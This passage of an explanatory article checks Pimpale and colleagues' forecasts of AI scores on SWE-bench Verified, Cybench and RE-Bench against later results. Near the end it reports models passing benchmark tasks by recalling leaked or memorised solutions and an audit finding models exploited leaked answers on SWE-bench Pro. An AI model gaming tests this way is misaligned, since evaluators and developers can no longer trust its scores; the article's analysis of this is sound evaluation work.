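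The paper is slightly inconsistent about its main result. Its introduction gives 55% and 85% for SWE-bench Verified, while its abstract and results section give 54% and 87%. Leaving out GPT-3.5 changes the low forecast by more than this discrepancy.

Better elicitation brings the forecast date for reaching 90% forward by 22 months on SWE-bench Verified, but by only six months on Cybench. The forecasts for January 2026 with and without better elicitation are 33 points apart on SWE-bench Verified and 11 points apart on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap is smaller on Cybench because few people had yet tried to optimise scaffolds for it. If so, better scaffolds had more room to raise scores on Cybench, and its forecast with better elicitation is less of an upper estimate than the one for SWE-bench Verified.

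The low forecasts for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified are almost equal in January 2026, but the Cybench forecast reaches 90% seven months earlier. Both use the same Elo forecast, so the difference comes from the second step, which predicts benchmark scores from Elo. The predicted odds of solving a task roughly quadruple each year on Cybench and nearly triple on SWE-bench Verified. The steeper Cybench curve is based on only 40 tasks.

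### Where the intervals come from

Pimpale and colleagues calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular data available. Usually, a computer draws a new dataset at random from the original, allowing repeats, so some models appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits both equations and records the date when the predicted score crosses the threshold. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the dates form the interval.

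The paper reports 10,000 bootstrap rounds but doesn't specify what the researchers resampled, though it was most likely the models. Kwa and colleagues, by comparison, state that they resampled families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then individual runs.

If the researchers resampled models, each model, including GPT-3.5, would be missing from about a third of the rounds. Leaving out GPT-3.5 makes the Elo line less steep and the predicted dates later. With so few frontier models, changes like this can make the intervals wide.

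All three intervals extend further after the predicted date than before it. For SWE-bench Verified, the interval starts five months before the predicted date of March 2026 and ends 18 months after it. For RE-Bench, it starts 16 months before the predicted date and ends more than six years after it. This happens because the time needed to reach a threshold is the remaining distance divided by the rate of progress. If the best model is 150 Elo points short and progress is 75 points a year, reaching the threshold will take two years. At 100 points a year it will take a year and a half, and at 50 points a year it will take three years. Slower progress therefore delays the date by more than an equal increase in speed brings it forward. Uncertainty about the slope in the second step has the same effect.

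The RE-Bench interval covers nearly eight years, so December 2026 is a weak prediction. METR's scores came from only eight models, and METR acknowledged putting little effort into elicitation.

The intervals, even the widest, account for the uncertainty from having few models but not for the possibility that the method itself is wrong. Every round of the bootstrap uses the same two equations, and none allows for a change in the pace of progress, a new kind of training or a scaffold much better than those in the data.

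The most likely such change was already under way, as developers were adding reasoning training and reinforcement learning on agent tasks, which rewards successful attempts. Nearly all the data came from models that had improved mainly through pre-training, and only one of the high-elicitation results used o1, so some of the authors thought even their own forecasts were too conservative.

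## How did the forecasts turn out, and why did some miss?

Most of the dates that Pimpale and colleagues forecast had passed by December 2026. The table compares their predictions with the best scores at the end of 2025 and with the month when a model first reached each threshold (90% on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, 1.0 on RE-Bench).

| Forecast | Predicted score, January 2026 | Actual score | Predicted date for threshold | Actual date |
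|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high elicitation | 87% | 80.9% | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified, low elicitation | 54% | about 76% | January 2028 | mid-2026 |
| Cybench, high elicitation | 66% | 82% | December 2026 | probably February 2026 |
| Cybench, low elicitation | 55% | no close match | June 2027 | no close match |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | December 2026 | by November 2025 |

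The figures 80.9%, 82% and 1.13 come from a review by Epoch AI. The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. All the others were too low, most of them by a lot, although some of the outcomes come from setups that differ from those used for the forecasts.

### SWE-bench Verified

The high-elicitation forecast was six points too high for January and about a month early for the threshold. It predicted a slow climb from 87% to 90%, but scores plateaued and then jumped 13 points, so the date was nearly right partly by luck. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and a summary of it, *Overview*, gives the model's score as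 93.9%.

The closest match for low elicitation is the SWE-bench leaderboard of Vals AI, a model-testing company that ran every model with the same minimal scaffold. Among models available by January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and GPT-5.2 scored 75.8%. These models were about a year ahead of the low-elicitation curve, which reaches that level only around January 2027. Claude Fable 5 later scored 95.0% with the same scaffold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model is dated 9 June, about 19 months before the forecast date for 90%.

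The Vals AI scaffold offers only a Bash shell, while the one that Pimpale and colleagues used also had a Python shell and a file editor. The extra tools should, if anything, have helped their agents. But they stopped every run at 50 messages or 2 million tokens. Vals AI mentions no message limit, and GPT-5.2 used 2.09 million tokens per task on average, so some of its runs would have hit Pimpale and colleagues' token limit.

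An older result gives a rough idea of how much the limits matter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% with the authors' scaffold and 49% with Anthropic's simple one, which let it work for longer. Its odds of solving a task were nearly twice as high with Anthropic's scaffold. Doubling the odds behind the 54% forecast gives about 70%, which would shrink the miss from 22 points to about six. This adjustment probably overstates the effect of the limits, because Anthropic had also put a lot of work into its tool descriptions.

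### Cybench

Anthropic's results suggest, but don't quite prove, that a model passed 90% in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports an average success rate of 93% for single attempts, and 100% if one success in 30 attempts is enough. The single-attempt figure is the one to compare with the forecast, since 30 attempts give a model far more chances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, published on 17 February, reports 90% and 100% on the same measures.

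Both models attempted only 37 of the 40 tasks because Anthropic left out three for infrastructure and time reasons. A score of 90% on the full benchmark requires solving 36 tasks, and Opus 4.6's 93% on 37 tasks equals about 34.4. It would have had to solve 1.6 of the three missing tasks on average, which is likely given its results on the rest. If it did, it reached the threshold ten months before the central forecast and two months before the start of the 95% interval.

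The low-elicitation forecast was probably even less accurate. Anthropic gave its models a code editor, a terminal and standard hacking tools, a setup similar to the paper's simple scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 79% on the same 37 tasks with single attempts, compared with a forecast of 55%.

### RE-Bench

The score of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's and covers five of the seven tasks. Google left out the other two because they need internet access, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google used METR's scaffold almost unchanged and gave the agent 16 two-hour attempts at each task. It counted the best attempt on four of the tasks. On the fifth it used the average, because the agent can't see its score on that task and so couldn't have picked out its best attempt.

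Counting the best of many attempts can raise a score considerably. If an agent has a 10% chance of reaching some result in one attempt, it has an 81% chance of reaching it at least once in 16 attempts. Google followed METR's procedure here, but it is unclear whether attempts were combined in the same way for the eight older scores used in the forecast. If those scores came from fewer attempts, part of the gap between 0.73 and 1.13 comes from the procedure.

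The outcome also depends on which tasks are used. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on three of the five tasks and roughly doubled their scores on the other two. The outcome lies inside the 95% interval, but that interval spans nearly eight years, so few outcomes would have fallen outside it.

### Did people forecast better than the formula?

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, most of the 421 respondents were early in their careers, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts can be compared with the formula's and with the best scores at the time.

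| Benchmark | Best score, end of 2024 | Formula | Median forecaster | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula was slightly closer than the median forecaster on the first two benchmarks, and both erred in the same direction. On RE-Bench, the forecasters were almost exactly right and the formula was far too low. The first column also provides a simple baseline, which the backtest lacked. A forecast of no change would have missed by 9 points, 47 points and 0.52. The formula beat that forecast on all three benchmarks, but by only three points on SWE-bench Verified.

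The formula's data did not include o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024 and that scored 71.7%. Some forecasters saw that score, but others saw only the previous best of 55%, because AI Digest updated its reference figures several weeks after the survey opened.

Forecasters who predicted high scores on RE-Bench argued that its tasks give fast feedback and suit reasoning models, and that developers would optimise for them. A curve fitted to older models can't account for these factors. On Cybench, the forecasters' reasoning made their predictions too low. Many thought that developers would avoid reporting high scores because these would suggest dangerous hacking ability, while others didn't extrapolate the trend and expected the tasks to stay hard.

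AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, was further off on SWE-bench Verified. Like the crowd and the formula, it overestimated 2025 scores, predicting 85% by the middle of the year. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the actual best as 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and calls progress on the benchmark "surprisingly slow". It estimates that, across all the scenario's numerical predictions, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

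### Did a new kind of training cause the misses?

Pimpale and colleagues listed a change in how developers train models as a limitation of their work, and warned that reasoning models might progress faster than even the high-elicitation forecasts.

The SWE-bench forecast for low elicitation was 22 points too low, and the one for high elicitation was six points too high. The two forecasts were 33 points apart, but the actual scores differed by less than five. Faster progress from new training can't explain both misses on its own, because it should have made both forecasts too low.

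The likeliest explanation is that developers trained models to do what elaborate scaffolds used to do for them, such as planning the work, testing a fix and trying again. Several results fit this:

- In 2024 a better scaffold nearly doubled the score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 33% to 62.2%. In 2026 Anthropic told Claude Opus 4.6 to use its tools more than 100 times and to write tests first, and the score rose from 80.8% to 81.4%.
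- On the Vals AI leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with only a Bash shell and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding product.
- Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% with the Bash shell and 85.8% in Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent.

A model trained to reason also seems to need training to act as an agent before it does well on these tasks. In the authors' own tests, the reasoning model o1-mini solved only 18% of the tasks, fewer than some models with lower chat ratings. A year later, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 41.4% in its reasoning mode on the Vals AI leaderboard, though it is a small and cheap model. Mistral released two models in December 2025. Its general-purpose Mistral Large 3 scored 41.4%, while Devstral 2, which it built for coding agents, scored 62.8%.

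Chat ratings largely miss this kind of progress, so the forecast can come out too low even if the predicted Elo is correct.

Training therefore probably accounts for much of the low-elicitation miss, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the looser run limits. The two also interact, since a longer run helps only a model that can use it. A cleaner test would run models from late 2025 in the paper's scaffold, with its 50-message cap, and calculate their Elo ratings on the early-2025 scale. That would show whether Elo rose faster than predicted or scores rose faster than Elo.

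Cybench scores also rose faster than forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, averaged 60% on single attempts, and Opus 4.6 averaged 93% less than five months later. The odds of solving a task rose almost ninefold in that time, while the forecast was for them to roughly quadruple in a year. The comparison exaggerates the pace somewhat, because Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line of models.

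### The other limits that the authors named

The authors correctly called their low-elicitation forecasts conservative. Weak elicitation may also help explain why the high-elicitation forecast for Cybench was 16 points too low, since few people had yet optimised scaffolds for that benchmark.

Apollo Research warned that readers should be very uncertain about the forecasts because there were so few frontier models. One of the three published 95% intervals, the one for Cybench, missed the actual score. If such intervals were accurate and independent, at least one of three would miss about 14% of the time, so one miss is weak evidence that the intervals were too narrow. The intervals also aren't independent, because all three use the same line for Elo. Chance variation in the score can't easily explain the Cybench miss, because with 40 tasks and a true success rate of 80%, it typically shifts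 a single run's score by only about six points.

The last limit was that the paper covered only three benchmarks. The authors named OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use, among those they had left out. Progress was fast there too, with the best score rising from 24.5% to 72.6% in 2025, above the 60% that the median forecaster in the AI Digest survey had expected.

High scores were also weaker evidence of real research ability than the term "expert-level" suggests. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro was "substantially below" the score at which it would start to worry about automated AI research, even though the model had passed 1.0 on RE-Bench. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are unusually tidy, with quick feedback and little happening in parallel. At Anthropic, none of 16 surveyed employees thought Claude Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher, although it had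 passed most of the company's thresholds on short research tasks.

### What does 90% on SWE-bench Verified mean?

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a perfect programmer.

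The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that require a detail missing from the issue. One task is to improve how the code checker Pylint handles type hints, but its tests import a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features the issue doesn't describe. The issue for one SymPy task describes a single bug, but the tests cover two more that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

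The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be roughly 84%, which would explain why scores stalled near 81%, short of the 87% forecast. Epoch AI had doubted that faulty tasks were holding scores down, because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10% and, in its own runs, 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model.

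Later scores were well above the supposed ceiling. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% on the Vals AI leaderboard, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports an average of 96.0% over five trials. A score of 97% means 485 solved tasks. Only 418 tasks are outside the faulty group, so Opus 5 must have solved at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged nearly or completely impossible.

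A model can pass such a task if it has already seen the answer. The tasks and their solutions are public, and developers train models on much of the public internet. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the Django web framework added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or task descriptions. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix with its exact line numbers.

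*BenchChecker* (2026) tried to measure how much contamination inflates scores by removing the tasks it identified as contaminated and recalculating the ten best results on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value. On tasks that take a person one to four hours, all ten fell by more than 20%, compared with less than 10% on shorter tasks, which suggests that models rely more on memory when a bug is hard.

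Memorisation is unlikely to fully explain the latest scores. According to *Overview*, Claude Mythos Preview's result held up after Anthropic filtered out tasks the model might have memorised. Opus 5 also scored 68.8% on DeepSWE, a benchmark with tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination, compared with 59.0% for Opus 4.8. Some of the "impossible" tasks may also have been unfair rather than impossible, since the function name that the tests expect can sometimes be guessed from a project's naming habits.

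OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks from other projects, but that benchmark has had problems too. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes an audit which found that models had exploited leaked solutions and scored "substantially worse" without them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) then repaired or retired 480 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks.

Pimpale and colleagues predicted when the published score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90%, and they were off by only a month. That score doesn't show that agents could fix nine out of ten real bugs by April 2026, because above about 84%, a higher score depends partly on passing tests that can reject a correct fix. The forecast assumed that scores could approach 100%, and they did, but perhaps partly because models remembered or guessed what those tests required.

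Correcting for contamination would change how accurate the forecast looks, but it is hard to do fairly. *BenchChecker* found drops of 8% to 11% for leading agents that used Claude 4 models. The same proportional drop would lower the 80.9% at the end of 2025 to between 72% and 74%, and the high-elicitation forecast would then have been 13 to 15 points too high instead of six. But the older scores behind the forecast had similar problems. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study which found that, in about a third of successful solutions, the answer was already in the issue text or its comments. A fair correction would have to adjust those older scores too, which would change the forecast.
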